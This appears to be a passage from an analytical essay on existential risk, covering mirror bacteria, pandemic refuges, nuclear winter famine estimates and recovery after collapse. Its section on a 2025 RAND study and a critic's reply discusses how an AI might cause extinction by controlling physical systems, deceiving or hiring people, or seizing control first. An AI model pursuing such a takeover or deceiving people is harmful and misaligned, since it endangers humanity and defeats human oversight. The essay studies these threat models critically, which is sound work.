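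### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which might be this kind of pathogen. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. All known life builds DNA from right-handed molecules and proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

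Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that a mirror bacterium could escape much of what keeps ordinary bacteria in check. An immune system recognizes invaders largely through molecules that fit together by shape, and a mirror-image shape may not fit. In experiments, immune cells have had trouble cutting up mirror-image proteins, a step in recognizing an invader, and these proteins have not reliably triggered antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy person clears them without noticing. Adamala and colleagues reason that mirror bacteria entering the same way might multiply unchecked if the immune system failed to respond.

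By the same reasoning, viruses that prey on bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. With few natural enemies, it might spread through soil and water like an invasive species. It might also infect a wide range of animals and plants. People would then be repeatedly exposed to it in their surroundings, however few of them were left.

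If this is right, several of the usual reasons to expect survivors would weaken at once. Rare genetic resistance might not help, because the bacteria would evade a mechanism that all people share. Isolation would help less, since wind, water and wildlife could carry the bacteria to places no traveler reaches. The disease would not die out for lack of human hosts. It could also threaten crops and livestock, so a sealed community would have to protect its food as well as its air. In the earlier formula, mirror bacteria would raise both the chance of a common cause and the chance that it destroyed every society it reached.

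The worst scenario for mirror bacteria that the paper "cannot rule out" is lethal infection in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. It does not claim that they would kill everyone. Its forecast extrapolates from experiments on separate molecules, because nobody has been able to test a living mirror bacterium against an immune system. The paper also notes that the bacteria would be worse at using many of the nutrients that living things produce. The accompanying 300-page technical report, quoted in McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, predicts that mirror organisms could "directly drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction". Extending that prediction to a widespread species such as ours would require a further argument.

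The warning is somewhat more credible because of who signed it. The signers included two Nobel laureates and some people who had wanted to create mirror bacteria themselves. They write that most of them were skeptical of the danger at first. They estimated that the ability to create mirror bacteria was at least ten years away, and two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health's *Mirror life*.

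Much of the published disagreement is about how near the threat is and how much research should stop because of it. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms remain a distant prospect and that fear of them should not halt work on the molecules. Adamala and colleagues also want research on mirror-image drugs to continue without new restrictions, but they would prevent anyone from making the full set of parts for a cell. It is still unclear how a human immune system would cope with a complete mirror bacterium, and nobody could test this directly without making one.

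The scientists asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and funders not to support it. According to *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024), several of them planned meetings for 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in France, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore, where others could examine their findings. In 2025 the International Bioethics Committee of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror-image cells. The recommendation has no legal force, so its effect depends on whether states, funders and laboratories follow it.

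### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, is the most systematic attempt so far to test whether people or machines could deliberately cause human extinction. Vermeer wrote it with an engineer and a mathematician, and the three tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, and set aside whether it would want to.

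They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Ordinary global warming would not be enough either, since people could move toward the poles. The clearest threat they found was the deliberate mass production of certain industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, though they were unsure what an AI would contribute to this.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND researchers' conclusion that they were "not able to determine" whether an engineered pandemic presents a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Vermeer's article in Scientific American goes a little further, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat and near-total lethality probably achievable. In both accounts, the obstacle is that an AI would still have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves,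 after the people who kept its power stations and data centers running had died.

The authors therefore argue that an AI would need four things in every scenario: the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without people. They conclude that the three threats could not plausibly cause extinction unless someone intended it. That may be true of the threats they examined, but it would not cover an organism that spreads on its own, such as a mirror bacterium, which could escape through a laboratory accident.

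Under their test, failing to find a conclusive scenario does not show that none exists, as the open verdict on pathogens illustrates. They add that a much smaller humanity would be more exposed to the next natural disaster, so extinction could follow even if a viable population survived the first catastrophe. Counting only the survivors of a single event therefore understates the risk of extinction.

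In a reply titled *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory objects that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that human analysts had thought of. It argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. The group also doubts that an AI would need advanced robots, since it could hire people or deceive them into acting for it.

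The second objection is the strongest because it removes RAND's main obstacle to extinction. Isolated communities offer little protection against a power that has centuries to search. But if one AI ruled the world before it killed everyone, the decisive loss would have been a takeover by a central authority, so a defender of the permanence claim could accept the whole argument. The first objection is hard to answer but also hard to use, because it would apply equally to any list of methods, however long.

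In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, calls the arguments for AI doomsday scenarios "sci-fi" and suggests that AI laboratories find them useful for recruiting. He is not responding to RAND's report, and he does not say which step in a pathogen scenario would fail.

### How many people could attempt it

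The risk also depends on how many people can cause a pandemic, and many researchers fear that AI could increase that number. Chatbots now score higher than experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but such tests cannot measure how well people carry out the physical work in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, while the other could use only the internet. Both groups attempted a set of standard tasks in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning who was in which group,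 and independent judges scored the results.

Four people in the AI group (about 5 percent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (about 7 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The data are therefore compatible with AI hindering people slightly or helping them a lot.

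The result counts against the idea that a chatbot in mid-2025 could turn an amateur into a competent virologist. It is much weaker evidence about the present. AI companies have since released much more capable models, and the trial did not include trained biologists, who could ask better questions and recognize a bad answer. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the interviewer mentions that scientists showed earlier in 2026 that AI models could design new viruses, though only ones that infect bacteria. Such tools are mainly useful to experts. Even a person who completed every task in the trial would still be very far from making a disease that could kill everyone.

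### Safeguards that need no central authority

Early detection makes most other defenses possible. RAND (2025) distinguishes a "fast" outbreak, in which a lethal disease spreads before anyone can develop a vaccine, from a "silent" one, which spreads unnoticed. HIV spread silently for decades before doctors identified AIDS in 1981. Any country can test its own sewage and air travelers for unfamiliar genetic material, and other countries benefit if it publishes the results. But a country that fears trade restrictions has a reason to keep quiet, and no authority can force it to report.

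Protective equipment can work even before scientists understand a disease. Suppose that masks, filtered air and reduced contact together prevent a fraction *e* of infections. Each infected person then infects (1 − *e*) × R0 others, and the epidemic shrinks if *e* is greater than 1 − 1/R0. With an R0 of 3, preventing just over two-thirds of infections is enough, while an R0 of 15 requires preventing more than 93 percent. Few countries could maintain that level of protection for long. However, humanity could avoid extinction without stopping the epidemic. If one person in ten thousand had reliable protection and enough food to outlast it, 820,000 people would survive.

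Islands offer natural protection. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the American governor of eastern Samoa kept infected ships out, and nobody there died of the disease. Neighboring Western Samoa, under New Zealand's administration, let in a ship from Auckland and lost about a fifth of its people. Eastern Samoa escaped because it could set its own policy, whereas a single authority over both territories might have closed both harbors or neither.

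Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, examined which island nations could serve as refuges from a pandemic that threatened the whole human species. They looked for places that could shut their borders, support their own people and eventually help restart civilization, and ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest. In a University of Otago announcement, Wilson compares a refuge to an insurance policy, which is useful only if someone has arranged it in advance.

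Economists call a refuge a "best-shot" good, because one that succeeds is enough to save the species. Several refuges are safer than one, as several independent societies are, because some can survive if others fail. A country can build a refuge for its own citizens without a treaty, and that refuge also protects the species. Preventing the release of a pathogen is a "weakest-link" good, because it depends on the least careful laboratory anywhere.

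A disease that spreads unnoticed would undo much of the protection that island refuges offer. If it were already circulating in Australia, New Zealand and Iceland when doctors first recognized it, all three would close their borders too late. A shelter whose staff always live in isolation, in overlapping shifts, avoids this problem only if newcomers quarantine for longer than the disease can stay hidden. Such shelters are expensive to run, and governments have little incentive to pay for them year after year.

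Most of these defenses would be partial at best against mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues think that drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and places but could not reverse the organism's spread through the world's ecosystems. That leaves prevention, which depends on the least careful country or laboratory. A divided world can probably manage it for now, because creating such an organism would take large investments and major technical advances, and a few governments and funders control most of the money. Prevention would become much harder once any laboratory succeeded, since others could copy the method, and removing the safeguards from a supposedly harmless version would be comparatively easy.

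## Nuclear winter and how many people it could kill

In a nuclear winter, soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather, and block sunlight over the whole planet. Many actors might one day be able to release an engineered disease, but only the nine nuclear states could start a nuclear winter. Even so, a war between two of them could starve people in countries that were not attacked.

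For a nuclear winter to cause famine, states must use warheads on or near cities, the cities must burn and produce soot, and the soot must rise into the stratosphere. The surface then has to darken and cool enough to ruin harvests, and governments have to fail to feed people by other means. The US Congress commissioned a review of this chain from the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) ran no models of its own, left out radioactive fallout and did not estimate the effects of any particular war. It judged that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how states would use their weapons, how modern cities would burn and how societies would react. The uncertainty also grows along the chain, because each estimate depends on the ones before it.

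### How many warheads

The National Academies committee proposed four scenarios for researchers to model: a large exchange between major powers involving 2,000 warheads, a moderate one involving 400, a regional war involving 150, and a state detonating a single weapon. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, but *Extinction of the human species* puts the world total at about 12,500, down from more than 70,000 in the 1980s. Some studies also assumed that states would fire everything they had. The committee thought a state would more likely fire about half its arsenal and keep the rest in reserve against its other rivals. It warned that the real number could be considerably higher or lower in each scenario.

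Climate modelers have often studied a bigger war between the United States and Russia. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, assumed 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons, each nearly seven times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They estimated that each country had close to 4,000 strategic warheads, including those in storage. Their war would use about 55 percent of the combined stock, and the committee's largest war about 25 percent. The estimate therefore depends on which warheads are counted and on the fraction that states would fire.

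### Why nobody has to intend it

Military planners aim at bases, factories and command centers, many of which are in or near cities, so smoke from burning cities would be a side effect. The smoke would also harm the attacker, even if the other side never fired back. Researchers call this "self-assured destruction", according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), an article in *Arms Control Today*. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that if enough Soviet cities burned, the cold could threaten the survival of the United States even after a successful first strike.

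A government that was certain of this would have a strong reason never to strike first. But a leader who believes that enemy missiles are on their way has minutes to decide, and may fear immediate defeat more than a disputed climate forecast. This is the fear in Bostrom's "safe first strike", and it could cause a war even though nuclear winter might make the strike unsafe for the attacker. A nuclear war may also be very difficult to keep small once it has begun.

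Two governments can impose the risk of nuclear winter on every other country, and those countries have little power to prevent it. In 2017 many of them backed a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, partly because of the climate effects, but no nuclear state has joined it. A central authority that held every warhead would have no foreign rival to fight, although a civil war could still divide its arsenal.

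### How much soot the fires make

A nuclear explosion gives off a pulse of heat that can set fire to things kilometers away. The blast then wrecks buildings and starts more fires, though it can also blow some out. Where there is plenty to burn, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, in which a strong column of hot air rises and draws in air from all sides. With less fuel, the fire may instead advance with the wind as a line of flame, and its smoke may not rise as high.

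A simple product gives the mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere:

*S* = *N* × *A* × *F* × *b* × *s* × *r*

*N* is the number of warheads that start city fires, and *A* is the area that each fire burns. *F* is the mass of burnable material per unit area, *b* is the fraction of it that burns, and *s* is the fraction of the burned mass that turns into soot. *r* is the fraction of the soot that reaches the stratosphere.

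Small errors in these quantities compound into a large one if they are all in the same direction. If the last five are each 30 percent lower than a modeler assumes, the total is 0.7^5, or about 17 percent, of the estimate, so an estimate of 150 million tonnes of soot would fall to 25 million. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

The National Academies committee found gaps in the evidence for nearly all of these quantities. Researchers have mapped the fuel in forests far better than the fuel in cities. Fires in old wooden cities may be poor guides to fires in modern cities, and nobody knows how well rubble burns or how much firefighters could do after an attack.

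The number of warheads is also a poor guide to the amount of soot. In commonly modeled scenarios, 500 warheads in South Asia produce 47 million tonnes, while 4,400 in a war between the United States and Russia produce 150 million. That is about 94,000 tonnes per warhead in the smaller war and 34,000 in the larger one, although every warhead has the same yield. The difference is probably because states would hit the densest targets first. If so, halving the number of warheads would cut the soot by less than half.

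### How much of it rises

Soot in the lower atmosphere usually lasts only days or weeks because rain washes it out, but in the stratosphere it can last for years. Black soot absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which can then rise and carry the soot higher. In 2017, smoke from forest fires in British Columbia rose from about 12 kilometers to more than 20 within a few weeks. That is good evidence that soot keeps rising once it is high enough, but weaker evidence about how much soot from a burning city would get that high.

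Coupe and colleagues used an earlier estimate of soot from the fires instead of simulating the fires themselves. The estimate was 180 million tonnes, and they rounded it down to 150 million, which allows for more loss to rain. They then simulated the release of this soot roughly 9 to 14 kilometers above the United States and Russia over one week in May. Their results therefore depend on the assumption that this much soot would rise that high, which the simulation could not test.

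Scientists at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, doubt that so much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. *Extinction of the human species* cites Reisner and colleagues, a Los Alamos team, who predict that a nuclear war would produce less soot, spread it less widely and do less damage to the climate. Ross reports that most researchers agree that a large mass of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial cooling worldwide. They disagree about how much fuel the fires would have, whether the fires would merge into firestorms and how high the smoke would go.

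Ross thinks institutional interests help explain the split. University and civilian government scientists have mostly found severe effects, while weapons scientists have stressed the uncertainties. In the 1980s Edward Teller, a physicist at Livermore and an advocate of nuclear superiority, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Teller did not directly deny that the climate might cool but argued that nobody could know by how much. Ross sides with the university scientists, though he grants that neither side has been politically neutral and that some of the criticism is fair. He also faults the laboratories for working apart from their civilian colleagues. A laboratory's stake in nuclear weapons is a good reason to check its assumptions but does not show that its fire models are wrong.

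The National Academies committee largely avoided ranking the rival studies and concluded that existing models often cannot predict how high the smoke from an intense city fire would rise. It asked modelers to test a range of heights, amounts and compositions of smoke, and recommended that US agencies organize comparisons in which many teams run the same scenarios. A United Nations scientific panel is also studying the effects of nuclear war and expects to publish its findings in 2027. Ross describes this as the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988. For now, the estimates of cold and famine depend on an amount of soot that scientists have not agreed on.

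### Darkness and cold

Coupe and colleagues compared a new climate model with an older one that Alan Robock, a member of their team, had run with other colleagues in 2007. In both, 150 million tonnes of soot caused a nuclear winter. In the newer model, sunlight heated the soot so strongly that some of it rose to about 80 kilometers. After one week the soot covered most of the Northern Hemisphere, and after two weeks it was drifting into the Southern Hemisphere. A war between northern countries would therefore darken the whole world.

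Only 30 to 40 percent of the usual sunlight reached the ground in the first six months. In the newer model, light stayed below 40 percent of normal for three years and took about ten years to recover. The Earth's average surface temperature fell by about 9 °C. In the last ice age, it was about 5 °C lower than now. The continents cooled more than the oceans, and summers in much of North America and Eurasia were at least 20 °C colder than normal for up to three years.

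The growing season, the run of frost-free days that farmers need, shrank in the second year to fewer than 50 days across much of the interior of the United States and most of Eastern Europe, and to fewer than 25 days everywhere in Russia. In Iowa, the nightly minimum rose above freezing only once in two years. Rainfall also dropped in places that stayed warm. Global precipitation fell by as much as 58 percent, and the Asian summer monsoon did not return for at least seven years.

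The main difference between the models was how long the soot lasted. In the newer model, soot particles could stick together into larger ones that fell out sooner. The amount in the air fell to about 37 percent of the original in 3.5 years, compared with 4.6 years in the older model. After ten years, the newer model had less than 2 million tonnes left and the older one had 19 million. The two models still produced similar cooling, which makes the climate part of the forecast more credible. But both omitted the organic compounds in real smoke, which might make the soot fall out faster. Coupe and colleagues call their scenario "a near worst case".

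### From harvests to famine

The best-known famine estimates come from Xia and colleagues. According to *Extinction of the human species*, they estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. They fed the simulated weather into a model of four staple crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat) and used a second model for ocean fisheries. They then calculated how many calories each country would have in the second year, after people had eaten the stored food.

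In the main calculation, all international food trade stops. People eat half of the grain that now feeds livestock, and animals eat the other half. Each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to survive and work while underweight, and everyone else gets nothing. The population is 6.7 billion, the 2010 total for the countries covered.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Yield of each (kilotons) | Killed by the explosions | Without food at the end of year 2 |
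|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the two largest wars, about 15 people would starve for each person the explosions killed. Even 5 million tonnes of soot would cut the calories from the four staple crops by 7 percent over the first five years, a larger drop than in any year since records began in 1961. With 47 million tonnes the loss would reach about half, and with 150 million it would reach about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. Fish would decline less than crops, but they provide too few calories to make up for the lost crops.

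Countries outside the war could suffer more from the cold than those that fought it. A war between India and Pakistan that produced 27 million tonnes of soot would cut the calories from these crops and fish by less than 10 percent in those two countries, not counting the war's direct damage. In France, China, Russia, the United States and other nuclear states farther north, it would cut them by 30 to 86 percent. Countries in Africa and the Middle East could lose the imports they rely on even if their own fields did fairly well.

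The estimates come from a single climate model, a single crop model and, for every war above 5 million tonnes, a single simulation. They leave out several things that would make the famine worse, including shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination and unequal sharing within countries. They also leave out ways people could reduce it, such as switching to hardier crops or moving farms to warmer regions, and they do not subtract the people who would already have died. These omissions partly offset one another, but nobody knows by how much.

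### Trade and emergency food

Much of the death toll in the smaller wars comes from the assumption that trade stops. The same team calculated that ending all food trade in 2010 would have left about 5 percent of people, or 350 million, without enough food even without a war. With 5 million tonnes of soot, sharing food equally worldwide would feed everyone well enough for normal activity. With 47 million tonnes, the world could still grow enough for everybody if people ate all the grain now fed to livestock, wasted no food at home and shared it equally among countries.

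So governments could in principle prevent most of the 2.5 billion deaths in that scenario. They would have to keep exporting grain after poor harvests, despite strong pressure at home to hold on to it. A central authority could order them to do this, and a treaty signed in advance might achieve part of the same result. Neither would help much with 150 million tonnes of soot, because the calories available worldwide would fall by 77 percent, from 2,855 to about 650 per person per day. Nobody could live on an equal share of that, so any survivors would have to get more than an equal share.

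Researchers have therefore looked for food that needs little or no sunlight. Candidates include mushrooms, protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas or hydrogen, and sugar made from wood in converted paper mills. Seaweed can also grow in dim, cool conditions. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes balanced diets based on such foods for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the air. Their feasibility depends on how much industry, energy supply and trade would survive, and on whether governments adopted sensible policies. Food factories would also have to reach a large scale before food stocks ran out, which might happen within a year, and many of the engineers and machines are in countries that warheads would hit.

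A food-exporting country could prepare by planting hardier crops. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself after a nuclear war. It considers several levels of cooling, including none, and assumes that the country would lose all imports and exports. It leaves out food stockpiled for export, mostly milk powder and frozen meat, because these stocks would last only a short time. New Zealand can plan for this without anyone's permission, but its plan would not feed the countries that now buy its food.

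### Ultraviolet radiation after the smoke clears

The soot would also damage the ozone layer by heating the stratosphere. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses existing climate simulations to estimate the effect on sunburn and skin cancer. Ozone loss lets more ultraviolet light through while soot blocks it, so people's exposure at any given time depends on which effect is stronger.

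With 5 million tonnes of soot, the ozone loss outweighs the soot's shading. Ultraviolet-B, the radiation that causes most sunburn, peaks at about 20 percent above normal in one simulation and up to 55 percent in another with newer chemistry. Xu and colleagues estimate 5,300 to 9,800 extra skin cancer deaths within 10 to 15 years, and 21,000 to 75,000 within a century. With 150 million tonnes, the soot first cuts ultraviolet-B by about 90 percent. The ozone layer is still thin as the soot clears, so ultraviolet-B rises to about 40 percent above normal in the eighth and ninth years. Because the dark years protect people, the larger war leads to about 16,000 fewer skin cancer deaths over the century.

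These figures use the population of the year 2000 and assume that people neither change their behavior nor die in the war or famine. Skin cancer would cause a tiny share of the deaths. The timing of the ultraviolet light matters more, because it would be strong just as temperatures recovered and farmers tried to expand their harvests again, and it might damage crops and livestock. Xu and colleagues did not quantify that damage, and the famine estimates also leave it out.

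### The distance from famine to extinction

With 150 million tonnes of soot, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the famine calculation have no food by the end of the second year. That leaves 1.4 billion with enough to eat. Explosions might kill up to 360 million of them, so between about 1 and 1.4 billion people survive, roughly the world's population in the nineteenth century.

The effects would be spread very unevenly. The United States, Russia and China would each lose about 99 percent of their food calories, while India would lose about two-thirds. In Australia, spring wheat would grow about as well as before or better, because the cooling would bring temperatures closer to what the crop needs. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. However, Australia's advantage depends heavily on how one model simulates spring wheat, and both countries could face fuel shortages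 and large numbers of refugees.

Extinction would require all of these places to fail too. Even if 99 percent of the remaining billion died, 10 million people would still be alive. RAND researchers likewise found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs caused much worse darkness. In simulations of that impact, tens of billions of tonnes of soot entered the air, more than a hundred times as much as in the worst nuclear war considered here, and sunlight fell so low that photosynthesis largely stopped in the sea. After a nuclear war, plants could still grow wherever it was warm and wet enough.

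The cold would also mostly end. In the newer of the two models that Coupe and colleagues compared, sunlight returned to normal after about ten years. Global temperatures remained 0.5 to 1 °C below their starting level for up to 15 years, with no sign of further warming, because the oceans had cooled and sea ice had spread. If temperatures never fully recovered, the planet would be about as warm as in 1980 or somewhat cooler, depending on when the war began, and farming would be possible across most of today's cropland. The National Academies committee mentions a worse possibility, in which spreading snow and ice reflect enough sunlight to cause a long-lasting ice age. People survived the last ice age, but they lived by foraging rather than farming.

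On current evidence, a nuclear winter could kill most of humanity within a few years but would be very unlikely to kill everyone. It would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors' descendants never rebuilt industrial civilization.

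## Whether survivors of a collapse would rebuild

A catastrophe that leaves survivors could still become permanent if the survivors die out or if their descendants never regain industry. Sienicki and Sienicki ask anyone who estimates the chance of recovery to state that the estimate assumes a collapse has already happened. If the chance of never recovering from a collapse is 3 percent, the overall chance of a permanent collapse could be much lower, since the collapse may never happen.

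### How few people would be enough

The most detailed estimates come from Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, which puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A thousand people is about one in eight million of those now alive. A smaller group would suffer more inherited disease but might still survive. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, but those founders lived among much larger populations, which survivors of a worldwide collapse could not do.

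Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and asks whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary cooling | Fairly unlikely |

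In each case she supposes that food, water, power and government fail almost everywhere for more than six months. The survivors then live on what remains in shops, warehouses and grain stores during what she calls the grace period. This period would be longer if fewer people survived, which would give them more time to learn to farm and fish. If several billion people survived, the supplies would last from a few months to a year, and she expects violent competition to kill a large share of them. Hundreds of millions might live on the same supplies for up to a decade. With only 800,000 people left, the scarcest goods would in theory last at least 50 years, and the limit would become spoilage rather than quantity.

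History gives some reason to doubt that survivors would learn to feed and shelter themselves fast enough. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition, fit and well supplied, died in the Arctic because they lacked the skills that kept the local Inuit alive. Rodriguez replies that survivors of a collapse would have knives, lighters, plastic bottles and books. She looked in a popular survival handbook for the knowledge such expeditions had lacked and found nearly all of it. But finding a technique in a book is much easier than using it while hungry. Her better argument is that one to two billion people already live by small-scale farming. If just a tenth of them kept their land and tools, more than 50 million people could feed themselves.

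In the third case, the 800,000 survivors might also be scattered in groups too small to last. If they lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of the English county of Oxfordshire to meet another. That seems manageable within a generation, even on foot. The estimate doesn't account for oceans and mountains, or for survivors who might avoid one another for fear of infection or attack. But Rodriguez thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all avoid one another for a generation.

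She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. Her estimate is a judgment rather than the output of a model. She spent between one and ten hours on most parts of the question and calls the result a first step.

### Separate groups and shared dangers

Rodriguez checks her conclusions with a calculation. She assumes that 8 million people survive in *n* groups, each with an independent 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that all the groups die out is then 0.99^*n*, which is about 1 in 3,000 for 800 groups of 10,000 people, 45 percent for 80 groups of 100,000, and 92 percent for 8 groups of a million.

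She does not believe the last two figures, because she finds it implausible that a group of 100,000 people, let alone a million, would have a 99 percent chance of leaving no survivors. The calculation also implicitly assumes that the members of a large group mostly live or die together. A group of a million contains a hundred groups of 10,000, and if each of those had an independent 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance that all hundred did would be only 37 percent.

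Whether the groups are independent matters most when there are many of them. If there is a 1 percent chance of a single event that kills every group, the chance that all of them die is at least 1 percent, however many groups there are.

| How the 8 million live | All die, independent failures only | All die, with a 1 percent common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 80 groups of 100,000 | 44.8% | 45.3% |
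| 8 groups of 1 million | 92.3% | 92.4% |

The common cause raises the risk about thirtyfold in the first row and hardly changes it in the others. Rodriguez says her figures understate the risk if the groups' fates are linked. In a scattered population, therefore, nearly all of the remaining danger comes from events that could reach everyone, and the best way to judge that danger is to look for such events.

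Radioactive fallout would probably leave large areas safe. An earlier study of a war with 10,000 megatons of explosives found lethal fallout over about 30 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. American and Russian arsenals now hold roughly 2,500 megatons, so Rodriguez scales the figure down to 7.5 percent. Untended nuclear power stations could add to the fallout, but Australia has only one reactor. Nuclear winter would affect every group of survivors, though unevenly, and would end within about a decade. Rodriguez worries more about all the survivors crowding into one habitable region, where a single drought or war could kill them, though she thinks this extremely unlikely.

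### Whether industry would return

In her second study, Rodriguez assumes that people survive but lose industry and farming, so their descendants start again as hunter-gatherers. She expects farming to return quickly. People in several separate regions invented it within about 5,000 years of one another, after the last glacial period ended some 11,700 years ago. Its invention seems to have depended more on a stable climate than on rare luck.

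Industry arose independently only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and we cannot tell from one case whether it was likely or a fluke. Even if it was likely, it would probably have arisen only once, because it spread around a connected world before anyone else could develop it. Some economic historians think other societies came close. Song China had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines in the eleventh century, but its growth stalled after the dynasty fell. Some scholars think a large enough market would have been sufficient for industry to arise, while others think colonies and cheap coal were also needed. A third group believes Britain also needed high wages, institutions that rewarded invention and a scientific culture, all at the same time.

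Rodriguez turns this disagreement into a range of waiting times. She assumes that, once people farm, the right conditions for industry appear at random with the same chance every year. If the average wait is *m* years, the chance that industry has returned after *t* years is

1 − exp(−*t*/*m*)

Her best guess is that an industrial revolution comes, on average, 10,000 years after the start of farming. On that estimate, nine out of ten histories would produce one between 500 and 30,000 years after farming began. Her pessimistic version supposes that Britain was lucky and that only one history in ten would have industrialized so soon, which raises the average wait to about 90,000 years.

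She expects the second attempt to be faster, and estimates how much faster by guessing a set of multipliers. Leftover materials, offset by scarcer natural resources, might multiply the speed by 0.5 to 1.5. Surviving knowledge might multiply it by 1.1 to 2, faster population growth by 1.1 to 3, and a possible aversion to technology by 0.9 to 1. The largest multiplier, 5 to 10, is for institutions and values such as property rights and the scientific method. Together, the multipliers make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years in her best guess and 1,000 to 33,000 in the pessimistic version.

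Rodriguez calls the multiplier for institutions very speculative, and the estimated recovery time depends heavily on it. Without it, recovery could take anywhere from a ninth as long as the first time to about twice as long. This multiplier is also the most likely to weaken over a long collapse. The scientific method might survive two generations of subsistence farming, but there is much less reason to expect it to survive fifty.

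### What the 97 percent measures

To get from a recovery time to the odds of recovery, Rodriguez asks whether a natural disaster such as an asteroid would kill everyone first. If the yearly chance of that is 1 in *T*, the chance of lasting *t* years is exp(−*t*/*T*). Her headline odds of 97 to 99.99 percent rest on a *T* of 870,000, which a 2019 paper by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall inferred from the long survival of the genus *Homo*. The same paper gives higher limits based only on the 200,000 years or more that our own species has existed. The risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The formula gives these chances of surviving until industry returns:

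| Recovery time | Risk 1 in 870,000 a year | Risk 1 in 87,000 a year | Risk 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 96% | 77% |
| 33,000 years | 96% | 68% | 9% |

The bottom right cell of this table is 9 percent. Rodriguez's own table gives 32 percent there, which does not follow from the rate and duration she states. The right-hand column is a worst case for natural disasters, but it shows how much the odds depend on a quick recovery.

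A deeper limitation is that the method estimates only whether people would survive long enough to industrialize, and assumes that they eventually would if they did. It therefore leaves out the possibility of a society staying at subsistence level forever, which is what an unrecovered collapse means. The odds also exclude human-made dangers, such as a persistent engineered disease.

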